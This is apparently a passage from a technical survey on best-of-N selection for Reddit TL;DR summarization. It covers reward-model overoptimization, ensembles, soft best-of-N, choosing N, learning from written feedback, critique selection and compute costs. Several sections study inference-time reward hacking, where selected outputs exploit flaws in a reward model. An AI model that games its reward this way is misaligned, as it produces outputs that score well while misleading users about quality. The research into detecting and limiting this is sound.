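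Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism. It subtracts a threshold from each candidate's score and divides the result by a constant to get the candidate's weight. Candidates below the threshold get a weight of zero. The program then draws new candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The constant limits how much the method can raise any output's frequency, so drawing more candidates doesn't keep shifting the results toward the highest scores.

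On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while inference-time pessimism's accuracy did not fall. But Sriraman and Block point out that in the same paper's experiments, best-of-N with the best N usually gave better results or needed fewer samples. Inference-time pessimism is more complicated and is mainly useful when the best N is unknown. Sriraman and Block propose their own variant, which also limits how far selection can favor rare outputs, and prove that its win rate does not decline as N grows.

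### Making the selector harder to fool

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. A summary that exploits a flaw in one of them may not exploit the others. Suppose that three reward models score candidates B and C from the roommate example:

| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (accurate) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| C (invents a lawsuit) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

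The first two models score C highest, but the third gives it a low score because of the error. B has the highest average score by a small margin. Ranking the summaries by the lowest score each received is more cautious and puts B clearly ahead. Neither rule would have helped if all three models had failed to penalize the error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles help reduce overoptimization. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, whose 2023 tests included summarization, wrote in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

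Shared errors explain why some of the problem remains. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze a simple case with m equally reliable models whose scores all have the same correlation η with one another. The ensemble is then worth

$$\frac{m}{1 + \eta(m-1)}$$

independent models. At η = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

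The two final reward models from the 2020 project appear to share many errors. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two agreed on 78.8% of pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer. If labelers are right about 80% of the time on these pairs, as their agreement with one another suggests, the smaller reward model is right about 76% of the time and the larger one about 84%. With independent errors, the models would agree on only about 68% of pairs. Some of the extra agreement probably arises because certain pairs are easy to judge. But both models learned from the same comparisons, so they could easily have learned the same mistakes. An ensemble should work better if its members learn from different data or start from different base models.

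Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers judge summaries that PPO and best-of-N had optimized against the previous reward models, then trained the final reward models on the enlarged dataset. About 15,000 of its roughly 65,000 comparisons include such a summary. This lets a new reward model learn from outputs that the old one scored too highly. The researchers did not measure how much this reduced overoptimization, and selecting summaries with the new model can expose new errors.

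### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-N, a method from Verdun and colleagues that Wang and colleagues build on, picks a candidate at random but favors those with higher scores. The probability of picking candidate i is proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

In the original roommate example, ordinary best-of-4 always returns C. Soft best-of-4 with λ = 1 returns C 53% of the time and the better summary, B, 35% of the time. It also returns A 10% of the time and D, the worst of the four, 3% of the time. Softening helps only if the highest scores are unreliable enough to justify these extra mistakes.

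*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests this on candidate summaries of a single TL;DR post. The researchers treated a reward model's scores as true quality for most of the 60,000 candidates but reversed the relationship at the top, so that a higher score there meant a worse summary. When the reversal covered the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onward. Because the researchers built in the error, the experiment shows that softening can correct it, but not how often real summary selectors fail this way.

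They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one and tested them as selectors on responses to general instructions. Some selectors improved the responses at first and then made them worse as N grew. Choosing a good λ or N avoided the decline. In other cases, the selector's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best choice was not to select.

A different approach changes the score before selection. Wang and colleagues describe two versions from Jinnai and colleagues. One adds a term for the candidate's probability under the base model, which penalizes unusual text. The other favors candidates that are close to the base model's other outputs, much like the consensus methods in ModeX and ConSUM.

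Adding probability to the score would also favor shorter TL;DR summaries. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the more probable of two summaries from the same model was longer in only 26% to 30% of pairs. Favoring shorter summaries could offset a reward model's bias toward length, but could also remove summaries that cover more of the post. Probability is also a weak sign of quality. It matched labelers' choices at most 62% of the time, and less than half the time for summaries from the PPO model.

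### Choosing N from results

The most direct way to avoid overoptimization is to measure true quality at several values of N and use the best one. One set of ratings can cover all of these values. Suppose people have rated 16 candidate summaries of a post and the selector has scored them. If 4 of the 16 are drawn at random, the top-scoring of the 16 is selected whenever it is drawn, which happens 25% of the time. The second-highest is selected 20% of the time, the third 16%, and so on. Weighting the ratings by these chances gives the expected quality of best-of-4, and recalculating the chances gives it for any other N up to 16. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this kind of estimate.

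HedgeTune, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses scored and rated outputs to solve for the peak. Let Q(u) again be the average true quality at rank u of the selector's ranking. The expected quality of the winner stops changing where

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

The term 1 + N ln u is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/N}$. At N = 64, that is the top 1.6% of the ranking. Drawing more than 64 candidates helps only if the summaries in this top group have a higher weighted average quality than those below it.

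The paper includes a theorem that true quality, if it stays within fixed limits, has at most one turning point as N grows. This is too broad. Suppose the only good summaries are those in the top 0.001% of the ranking and those between the top 10% and the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then returns a good summary about 93% of the time at N = 32, 6% at N = 5,000 and nearly 100% at N = 1 million, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if quality rises and then falls only once along the ranking, which seems a reasonable assumption for many selectors. A developer can check for other peaks by plotting the whole curve.

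Rating many candidates for each post is expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues need only one output per prompt with an observed result, such as a click or a preference rating. They weight each output by how much more often best-of-N would return it, and use a second model's predicted ratings to reduce noise. Their method still gets less information from the same data when N is large, because most of the weight falls on a few high-ranking outputs. With weighting alone, 1,000 rated outputs are about as informative as 440 ratings of actual winners for best-of-4, but only about 31 for best-of-64.

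This makes it risky to choose the N with the highest estimate, since a few lucky ratings could put a large N on top. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. For each N, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, adjusted for comparing several values of N at once. They choose the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, this rule is very unlikely to make the outputs worse on average.

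An example from GSM8K shows why some measure of true quality is necessary. For three base models, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with N, while their accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer who looked only at the scores would have kept adding candidates.

An N chosen this way is right only on average across posts. It can be too large for a post where the selector tends to overrate poor summaries, and Huang and colleagues note that the safe limit for an individual prompt may be impossible to know. Changing the base model or the selector can change the best N, so either change requires new ratings.

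## How does selection work together with written feedback?

Written feedback can lead a model to summaries it would rarely write on its own, and selection can then pick the revisions that use the feedback well. Best-of-N alone helps little when the base model nearly always makes the same mistake, such as misreading the promise to pay in the roommate example as a refusal. A single comment, "She hasn't refused, she says she'll pay once her new job starts", might be enough to get a correct summary on the next attempt.

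The most detailed experiment on summaries, from 2023, used GPT-3 models. People preferred selected revisions to unselected ones, and the best system combined feedback with best-of-64 sampling. But the experiment lacked some comparisons that would show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

### How ILF works

A comparison records which of two summaries a person prefers but not why. Scheurer and colleagues designed Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) to use the reasons as well. One round has five steps:

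1. A model writes a summary of each post.
2. A person reads the post and the summary and writes a comment on the summary's most important flaw.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes N refinements.
4. A selector picks the refinement that best incorporates the comment.
5. The developer fine-tunes a model to write the chosen refinement when given only the post.

After step 5, nobody has to write feedback on new posts, because the model has learned to produce the improved kind of summary directly.

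Scheurer and colleagues ran this on 5,000 TL;DR posts with N = 5. They used text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, to write the first drafts and the refinements and to act as the selector. OpenAI's interface didn't allow customers to fine-tune that model, so step 5 used the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The model trained on the refinements therefore differed from the one whose drafts had received the feedback.

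The 31 annotators wrote free-form comments averaging 20 tokens. For each post, the same annotator also compared two other summaries and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The comparisons trained a reward model, and the ideal summaries became the human standard for the tests. That standard is harder to beat than the 2020 project's, which was the Reddit users' own summaries, because people preferred the annotators' summaries 72% of the time.

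Few models of the period could use written feedback. In a preliminary test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specific insults from a sentence containing up to ten. The largest model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and under 2% for two smaller ones.

Step 4 is best-of-N applied to revisions, and the paper derives it from a more general rule. In the derivation, an ideal model writes each summary with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where R is the selector's score. To train a model toward this ideal, a developer could use all N refinements, weighting each by its probability under soft best-of-N, with β in place of λ. This treats all the refinements as equally likely to have been generated. Scheurer and colleagues then let β go to infinity, which gives the top refinement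 all the weight. If two refinements score 0.75 and 0.70, a β of 10 would split their combined weight 62% to 38%, but an infinite β gives the second one none. Training on only the top refinement relies heavily on the selector, which turned out to be only slightly better than chance.

### What feedback and selection each add

Scheurer and colleagues had people rank several kinds of revision against the first draft for 500 posts. Other workers checked whether each revision fixed the main flaw named in the feedback. The standard errors are about two percentage points.

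| Summary | Win rate against the first draft | Fixed the main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with feedback, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with feedback, best of 5 | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Annotator's own summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

About half of the improvement in win rate came from simply asking the model for a better summary. Feedback added 4.5 points and selection another 5.2. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the specific flaw by 19 points, while selection raised it by 8.

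A large increase in fixed flaws brought only a small increase in preference. A revision can fix the flaw described in the comment but introduce another, and a revision written without feedback can improve the summary in ways the comment didn't mention.

The annotators' own summaries fixed the main flaw only 74% of the time, even though the same person had just described it. The 48-token limit may have forced some annotators to leave the point out, or the workers who checked the summaries may have applied a stricter standard. Either way, 74% is a more realistic target for the model than 100%.

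Scheurer and colleagues conclude that feedback is important "especially when using Best-of-N sampling". The table can't show this, because they did not select among refinements written without feedback. If selection had added five points there too, feedback and selection would each help without making the other more effective.

### The longest refinement did at least as well

The selector in step 4 asks text-davinci-001 whether the new summary incorporates the feedback. It turns the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score the same way the OPT-13B reward model does, and averages the score over five versions of the prompt, two of which ask for "True" or "False" instead. An author who had not yet worked on the project wrote all five.

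To test each selector, people compared the refinement it chose with a randomly chosen one on 200 posts. The standard errors are about three points.

| Selector | Win rate against a random refinement |
|---|---|
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |
| Reward model built on OPT-13B | 63.3% |
| Reward model built on GPT-3 | 61.8% |
| Prompted model, average of five prompts | 56.0% |
| Similarity to the feedback | 48.3% |

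If the random refinement is drawn from the same five, it is the selected one a fifth of the time, so even a perfect selector would have a win rate of only 90%. Of the 40 points between chance and 90%, the prompted selector gained 6, and choosing the longest refinement gained 15. Disagreement among the human judges lowers the achievable maximum somewhat.

Averaging the five prompts did not make the selector better than the individual prompts. Used separately, they had win rates between 50.0% and 58.0%, with a mean of 55.1%. Averaging is still a sensible choice for a developer who has no human ratings and can't tell which prompt is the bad one.

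Picking the longest refinement worked well here because the first drafts were too short. They averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41. Most of the feedback was about missing information, which a longer refinement was more likely to have added. The 48-token limit also kept the rule from selecting summaries that were too long. The researchers' software deleted any unfinished sentence at the end of a summary, so a refinement that hit the limit could lose its last sentence. Picking the longest would tend to avoid these truncated summaries.

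The reward models were trained on 5,000 human comparisons but did no better than counting tokens, so they may have relied mostly on length. A test on refinements of equal length would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The prompted selector also has a weakness built into its question. Suppose the first draft is candidate C from the roommate example, which wrongly says that the roommate refuses to pay and that the writer is going to court. The annotator may mention only one flaw and writes, "The writer wants to avoid going to court." Two of the refinements are:

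- "Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and refuses to pay. I want to avoid small claims court because we share friends. How do I ask again?"
- "Former roommate owes me 400 dollars for electricity and says she'll pay once she starts a new job. I want to avoid court. How do I ask again?"

Both incorporate the feedback, so an accurate selector should answer "Yes" to both, but only the second is a correct summary. Annotators said their comment covered every important flaw in 92% of cases, so this problem should be uncommon. Still, a selector that judges overall quality would avoid it.

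Scheurer and colleagues nevertheless used the prompted selector to make their training data. They described the length rule as specific to the task, and it would fail wherever first drafts are too long. The trained reward model would probably have chosen better refinements, so the ILF results below may understate what the method could do. But using it would have added comparison data to a method that the researchers wanted to test on written feedback alone.

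### Why similarity to the feedback worked only once

The selector that failed in this test had looked promising a year earlier. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) sampled 20 refinements for each of 100 posts and used an embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, to choose the one closest in meaning to the feedback. The chosen refinements beat the first drafts 67.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for randomly chosen ones. The standard errors were about three points, so this evidence was at best suggestive.

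The method suited the way the feedback was written. Two of the researchers wrote it, following instructions to say how to improve the summary. For a post by a woman who suspected that her boyfriend had lied about visiting an old flame, the feedback was to add that the visit would have been early in the relationship, that he had denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied to her before. The chosen refinement contained all three points. Feedback like this is almost a draft of the ideal summary, so a good refinement should resemble it.

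The annotators in the 2023 experiment had no such instructions. A comment such as "This misses the main point" doesn't resemble any particular summary. A comment about a false statement can lead the selector to the wrong choice, because it usually has to repeat the statement. For example, "She isn't taking her roommate to court" has nearly the same content as a summary that says she is. The most similar refinement may therefore be one that kept the error.

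The 2022 experiment also suggested that feedback helps most when the first draft is poor. When evaluators ranked the draft fourth out of five summaries, refinements with feedback beat it 83% of the time, compared with 49% for refinements without feedback. When they ranked it second, the figures were 8% and 31%. The idea is plausible, but Scheurer and colleagues grouped the drafts in a way that exaggerates the pattern. A draft ranked second has lost to only one of the other four summaries, so most of them must have low win rates against it. Refinements without feedback were also often exact copies of the draft, which count as ties and keep the win rate closer to 50% whether the draft is good or bad.

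### Adding best-of-64

In the 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues also used selection on the ILF model's output. They sampled 64 summaries of each new post and returned the one that the OPT-13B reward model scored highest. This combined both kinds of feedback, since the ILF model was trained using written feedback and the reward model was trained on comparisons. Evaluators ranked the results alongside those of four other methods on 698 posts. The standard errors are just under two points.

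| Method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned to write feedback and then a refinement | 26.1% |
| GPT-3 tuned on human summaries | 35.4% |
| ILF | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 from text-davinci-001 | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 from the ILF model | 50.8% |

Selection raised ILF's win rate by about 15 points, and evaluators then liked its summaries about as much as the human ones. With the same selector, the ILF model's win rate was 5.7 points higher than text-davinci-001's, roughly twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests that tuning the base model on refinements brought a gain that selecting among text-davinci-001's summaries did not.

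The ILF model reached 50% with best-of-64 sampling, but this doesn't show that written feedback was responsible. The experiment didn't test best-of-64 sampling on the GPT-3 model tuned on human summaries. That model's single summaries were about as good as ILF's, so it might also have reached 50% with 64 candidates. A GPT-3 model tuned on the unrevised first drafts would have been another useful control, because the ILF model and text-davinci-001 differ in more than their exposure to refinements.

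The combined system also used more human work than either part alone. It needed 5,000 written comments and 5,000 comparisons, and each comment took about three times as long as a comparison. If the time spent on comments had gone to more comparisons, the selector might have improved enough to match the combined system on its own.

We also can't tell whether the two gains add together, because the evaluation left out single summaries from text-davinci-001. A separate evaluation included them, but its numbers aren't comparable. ILF's win rate there was 31.3% instead of 36.0%, even though both evaluations used the same ILF and human summaries. The evaluators had ranked the summaries alongside different alternatives, and human rankings are noisy.

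That noise also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that ILF is better than tuning on human summaries. With 5,000 training posts, ILF led by 2.4 points in the separate evaluation and by 0.6 in this one. Even a tie would be surprising, because people clearly preferred the human summaries to the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for GPT-3 to imitate. Before any tuning, the refinements were more predictable to GPT-3, with an average loss of 1.37 compared with 1.61 for the human summaries.

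The worst method in the table trained GPT-3 to comment on a draft from text-davinci-001 and then revise it, all without human help. The researchers attribute its poor result to the difficulty of learning both tasks and to possible limits in the model, the amount of data or the training settings.

### Repeating the process

A developer can repeat ILF by collecting feedback on the tuned model's summaries, selecting new refinements and tuning again. Scheurer and colleagues tried up to three rounds, with 100 posts in each. They compared the resulting models with one tuned on the same total number of refinements, all from the first round.

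| Refinements used | Tuned one round at a time | Tuned on all rounds at once |
|---|---|---|
| 200, from two rounds | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| 300, from three rounds | 50.9% | 55.6% |

The standard errors are 1.9 points, so only the 55.6% is clearly different from an even split. The researchers suspect that a model tuned one round at a time forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. Forgetting could explain the difference in the bottom row, but not why training on two rounds of data together brought no benefit.

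The rounds were probably too small for a good test. In the separate evaluation, GPT-3 tuned on 100 refinements won only 19.6% of comparisons with human summaries, while text-davinci-001 won 22.5%. ILF needed more than 100 examples to be useful, so each round added little.

### Selecting critiques as well as revisions

In ILF, a person comments on every draft used for training. If a model writes the comments instead, a system can give feedback on each new document and select among the comments too. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, tested this as a way of removing factual errors from summaries. Their system works in three stages:

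1. Models check each sentence of a summary against the source.
2. For each sentence that fails, models write critiques that name the error and suggest a fix.
3. Models revise the summary, changing as little as possible.

Two models, or two copies of the same model, handle each stage. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the second and third stages, each model writes its own version, and the two vote on which is better. If they disagree, they read each other's reasons and vote again, for up to ten rounds. This is selection with N = 2 and two judges. The researchers also tried letting each model rewrite its own version after reading the other's.

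Selection was generally safer than rewriting. After automatic error detection, selected critiques identified the same error as a human annotator in 68% to 70% of cases, compared with 62% to 68% for rewritten critiques. MiniCheck, a separate model that checks sentences against a source, scored the revisions for accuracy. Two copies of GPT-4o did about equally well with either approach, but two copies of Claude scored 82.5 with selection and 79.1 with rewriting.

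Choosing between revisions added little to the gain from written feedback. The original summaries had an average MiniCheck score of 78.3. A single GPT-4o revision, guided by selected critiques, raised this to 84.6, and choosing between two revisions raised it to 84.9. Wan and colleagues note that outputs from the same model varied little, so the judges had almost nothing to choose between.

Finding the errors was a bigger problem than describing them. When human labels showed which sentences were wrong, a single model's critiques identified the right error at least 95% of the time. Without those labels, the system reported no error in about 29% of cases where people had found one, and choosing between critiques can't help with an error that neither model detected.

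The full system improved the MiniCheck score on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Original summary | GPT-4o alone at all three stages | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum (interviews) | 74.4 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| MeetingBank (meetings) | 82.1 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| UltraChat (chat dialogues) | 77.6 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

Most of the gain came from detecting errors, criticizing them and revising the summary. Using two models and selection added 3.2 points on interviews and about 1 point on the other datasets. Asking GPT-4o to correct a summary without first detecting or criticizing its errors lowered the MeetingBank score from 82.1 to 76.9. In the ILF experiment, however, people liked revisions made without feedback. The two experiments had different goals, and a revision that adds information can please readers while introducing new mistakes.

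People didn't evaluate the final summaries. The researchers did grade 25 summaries to check their other measure, a five-point grade from GPT-4, and their grades had a moderate rank correlation with GPT-4's (0.46). GPT-4's grades for the full system and for GPT-4o alone were within 0.2 points of each other on every dataset.

Another test measured how often models could pick the only faithful summary from a set. On MediaSum, GPT-4o and Claude together succeeded 92.3% of the time with the smallest sets but only 45.5% with the largest. Each percentage is based on about a dozen cases, so the true drop could be much smaller. Accuracy on MeetingBank also fell, from 81.3% to 62.5%. If the pattern holds, adding candidates would make this kind of selector less likely to find the faithful summary.

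### Does revision add anything to best-of-N?

A system that revises and selects should do better than one that only selects. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on general chat requests. A model trained on human feedback comments on a response, and another model, trained on human edits that followed such feedback, revises it. A reward model then selects among the revisions. The table shows scores on Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult requests.

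| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One response | 85.0 |
| One response, revised once | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 responses | 88.5 |
| Best of 16 revisions of one response | 89.6 |
| 16 responses, each revised, best revision | 90.2 |
| 8 responses, each revised using 16 comments, best revision | 91.0 |
| The same with a newer selector | 92.7 |

The system with eight responses generated about as many tokens as best-of-16 and scored 2.5 points higher. Their 95% confidence intervals touch only at 90.0, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Changing only the selector added another 1.7 points, though those intervals overlap.

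The evidence from human judgments is weaker. In a test on 44 requests, annotators preferred the full system's response 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and rated the other 21 pairs about equal. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The test also compared the system with a single response from the original model, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the system to best-of-16.

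The comments were useful mainly on difficult requests. An editing model trained with them scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, while one trained the same way without them scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the model trained without comments did better, 67.4 to 64.4. Summarizing a TL;DR post may be more like the easier requests, since a competent model can often find its own omissions by rereading a few paragraphs. Summaries of long or technical documents might benefit more from feedback.

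Wang and colleagues also had to select the comments, because many described a response without suggesting how to improve it. Their selector counted the words "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". They generated up to 64 comments and kept the 16 with the most of these words. Increasing the number of useful comments from 2 to 16 raised the score from 87.0 to 89.0. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a more compute-intensive method for summaries, in which a judge chooses the better of two critiques and is told to focus on the suggestions for improvement.

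### Keeping the best version

Another way to combine the techniques is to revise one summary repeatedly and return the best version. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model grade a summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explain each grade. The explanations for low grades become feedback for the next revision. Revision stops when every grade is high enough or the system reaches its revision limit. If no version passes, the system returns the one whose lowest grade is highest.

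Suppose three versions get these grades, leaving out overall quality:

| Version | Clarity | Accuracy | Coverage | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| First revision | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second revision | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The system returns the first revision, although the second has a higher average. Selection protects against a revision that fixes one flaw but creates another. A system that always returned the latest version would have given the reader an inaccurate summary.

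Human evaluators preferred the refined summaries in 89% of cases, and low-quality summaries improved by up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage. The whole process can therefore repair poor summaries, but these results don't separate the effect of keeping the best version from that of revising.

The same grades are used to guide the revision, decide when to stop and choose the winner. If the grader misses an invented lawsuit, the feedback won't call for a correction and the version's grade won't reflect the error. A separate selector would have a better chance of catching it. *LongSumEval* (2026) bases its feedback on whether questions about key information can be answered from a summary of a long document, which is more specific than a grade. It turns the unanswered questions into instructions for the next revision.

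A model's own feedback can also end the process too early or prolong it for no reason. In *ATLAS* (2026), a model that checked its own answers accepted the first draft on most questions, so there was usually nothing to select from. In *CriticGEC* (2026), which corrects Chinese grammar, the critic's feedback on one sentence alternated between replacing "a foundation for" with "a safeguard for" and changing it back, although both were acceptable. On mathematics, *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts beat repeated revision, whereas *ReAPO* (2026) found retries more efficient at large budgets when the model received a checker's report that its first attempt had failed.

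### Feedback can improve or damage the selector

Written feedback can also help train the selector. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts critique a model's descriptions of videos. The model revised each description, and the experts corrected their critique until the new description was accurate. The researchers then trained one model to write, critique and score descriptions.

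To measure how much critique quality mattered, researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors in the training critiques. They then tested how often the resulting models scored a corrected description above the original. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy as a selector |
|---|---|
| Checked by a second expert | 89.8% |
| Not checked | 73.1% |
| Flaws named but no fixes given | 67.2% |
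| Some flaws left out | 56.6% |
| Some false criticisms | 47.1% |

False criticisms did the most harm, leaving the selector no better than guessing. Critiques that named a flaw without giving the fix were less harmful but still much worse than complete ones. ILF's annotators were free to write critiques without fixes, but these may do less harm on TL;DR posts, because the model can find the missing detail in the post.

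Cen and colleagues found that asking the selector to write a critique before scoring lowered its accuracy on all five aspects of the descriptions they tested, from an average of 89.8% to 79.6%. A mistaken critique probably influenced the score that followed it. When the selector gave its score first and wrote the critique afterward, its average accuracy was 90.6%, almost the same as without a critique.

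## What does it cost, and could the compute be better spent?

Choosing the best of 64 TL;DR summaries takes about 15 to 130 times as much computation as writing one, depending on how much work the software can reuse. The reader may not wait much longer, because a computer can write the candidates in parallel. Training a model to imitate its own selected outputs replaces most of this extra computation with a single training run, but loses some of the gain from selection. Revising or merging drafts might use the same computation better, but the evidence comes from chat, mathematics and code, and it conflicts.

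### Counting the tokens

With a 400-token post, 48-token summaries and N = 64, the base model generates 64 × 48 = 3,072 tokens. The reward model processes each summary together with the post, which is 448 tokens per candidate and 28,672 in total, or about nine times as many as the base model generates.

Most of that reading is repetition, since the post is the same every time. A language model's internal results for a piece of text don't depend on what comes after it, so software can store the results for the post and reuse them for every summary, which is called caching. The table counts every token that either model reads or writes.

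| | Base model | Reward model | Total | Compared with one summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, no selection | 448 | 0 | 448 | 1 |
| Best of 64, no caching | 28,672 | 28,672 | 57,344 | 128 |
| Best of 64, base model caches the post | 3,472 | 28,672 | 32,144 | 72 |
| Best of 64, both models cache the post | 3,472 | 3,472 | 6,944 | 15.5 |

If the two models are the same size, these totals are roughly proportional to the amount of arithmetic. They underestimate how long writing takes, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

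Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *BOND* that N outputs generally take N times as much compute as one. That estimate is fair for long answers to short questions, but too high for short summaries of a longer document if the software caches the document.

A judge that compares candidates in pairs can use far more compute than a reward model. A knockout tournament among 64 candidates needs 63 comparisons, because each one eliminates a candidate. Comparing every candidate with every other takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. The judge processes the post and two summaries each time, or 496 tokens, so without caching the knockout takes about 31,000 tokens and the full set of comparisons about a million. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel the judge's bias toward one position, doubles these numbers. If the judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each choice, even a knockout that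 shows each pair only once generates 12,600 tokens, four times as many as the candidates contain.

The knockout is cheaper than comparing every pair of candidates, but less reliable. The best candidate has to win six rounds in a row, and if the judge correctly picks it 90% of the time in each round, it wins all six only 53% of the time. When every pair is compared, one mistake matters much less.

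Grading each candidate separately needs only 64 judgments, but it often works worse than comparing candidates directly. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on ten responses per prompt. Direct comparison usually picked better responses, because judges grading from 1 to 5 gave so many responses the top grade that the choice among them was close to arbitrary.

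A developer can use a reward model, which takes less compute, to narrow the candidates for a judge. If the reward model scores all 64 candidates and the judge compares only the top four, in both orders, the judge makes 12 comparisons and reads about 6,000 tokens. The judge can catch an error in the top-ranked summary, but it can't choose a good summary that the reward model ranked fifth.

### Waiting time

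Increasing N can require much more hardware while barely lengthening a reader's wait for a summary. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that waiting time hardly depends on N as long as all the candidates fit on the available processors. In their tests, one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory could generate 120 responses at once. Generating 480 took four GPUs, or one GPU for four times as long.

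Best-of-N sampling uses extra hardware time even when the reader doesn't notice it. A GPU that writes 64 summaries of one post could have summarized 64 posts instead. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an N-fold loss of throughput, the amount of finished text a system produces in a given time.

The selector also adds some waiting time. A reward model can score all the candidates together once they are finished. A knockout tournament among 64 candidates needs six rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before. Comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons and 32 times as much computation as the tournament, but the comparisons could in principle all run at once, so this method could return an answer sooner given enough hardware.

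### What the training data costs

Training a reward model also requires human comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators on the three tasks in the ILF experiment. The last column shows the average time multiplied by 5,000, the number of posts in their training data.

| Task | Average time | Time for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two summaries | 61.5 seconds | 85 hours |
| Write a comment on a summary | 182.5 seconds | 253 hours |
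| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 272 hours |

The averages exclude anything that took less than 20 seconds or more than seven minutes, so the actual hours worked may differ. The data and human evaluations together cost $40,000. That is 4 cents per summary over a million summaries, but $4 per summary over 10,000, which is probably more than the computation costs.

Comparing summaries was three times as fast as writing one. This fits Liu and colleagues' point that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Writing a comment was barely faster than writing a summary, although comments were half as long on average. Reading the post and deciding what matters in it presumably take much of the time in both tasks.

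The 253 hours spent on comments would have been enough for almost 15,000 more comparisons, bringing the total to about 20,000. In the 2020 project, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so the two doublings from about 5,000 to 20,000 would add about 2 points. Scheurer and colleagues' own selector improved faster between 1,000 and 5,000 comparisons, at a rate that would add about 5 points. Either gain would be useful, but the extra comparisons would not give the base model any new information about how to write a summary.

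The 2020 comparisons took longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of 64,832 comparisons required thousands of hours of labelers' time, compared with about 1,100 hours if each had taken 61.5 seconds. Their labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, which probably explains some of the difference.

### When training once is cheaper

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can use the same reward model, so collecting the human comparisons to train it costs the same for both. They differ in when they use compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with reinforcement learning. The trained model then needs no more compute per summary than the original model. Best-of-N skips this training but needs extra compute for every summary.

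Training becomes cheaper after a number of summaries equal to

$$\frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{extra cost of best-of-N per summary}}.$$

A total of 320 GPU-days is 27.6 million GPU-seconds. If best-of-64 uses 2 extra GPU-seconds per summary on the same hardware, the two methods use the same GPU time at about 14 million summaries. A service that summarizes a million posts a day would reach that number in two weeks, while one that summarizes a thousand a day would need 38 years. Best-of-8 uses about an eighth as much extra GPU time per summary, which raises the break-even point to about 110 million summaries. Faster GPUs reduce the GPU time for both methods, so they don't change the break-even points much.

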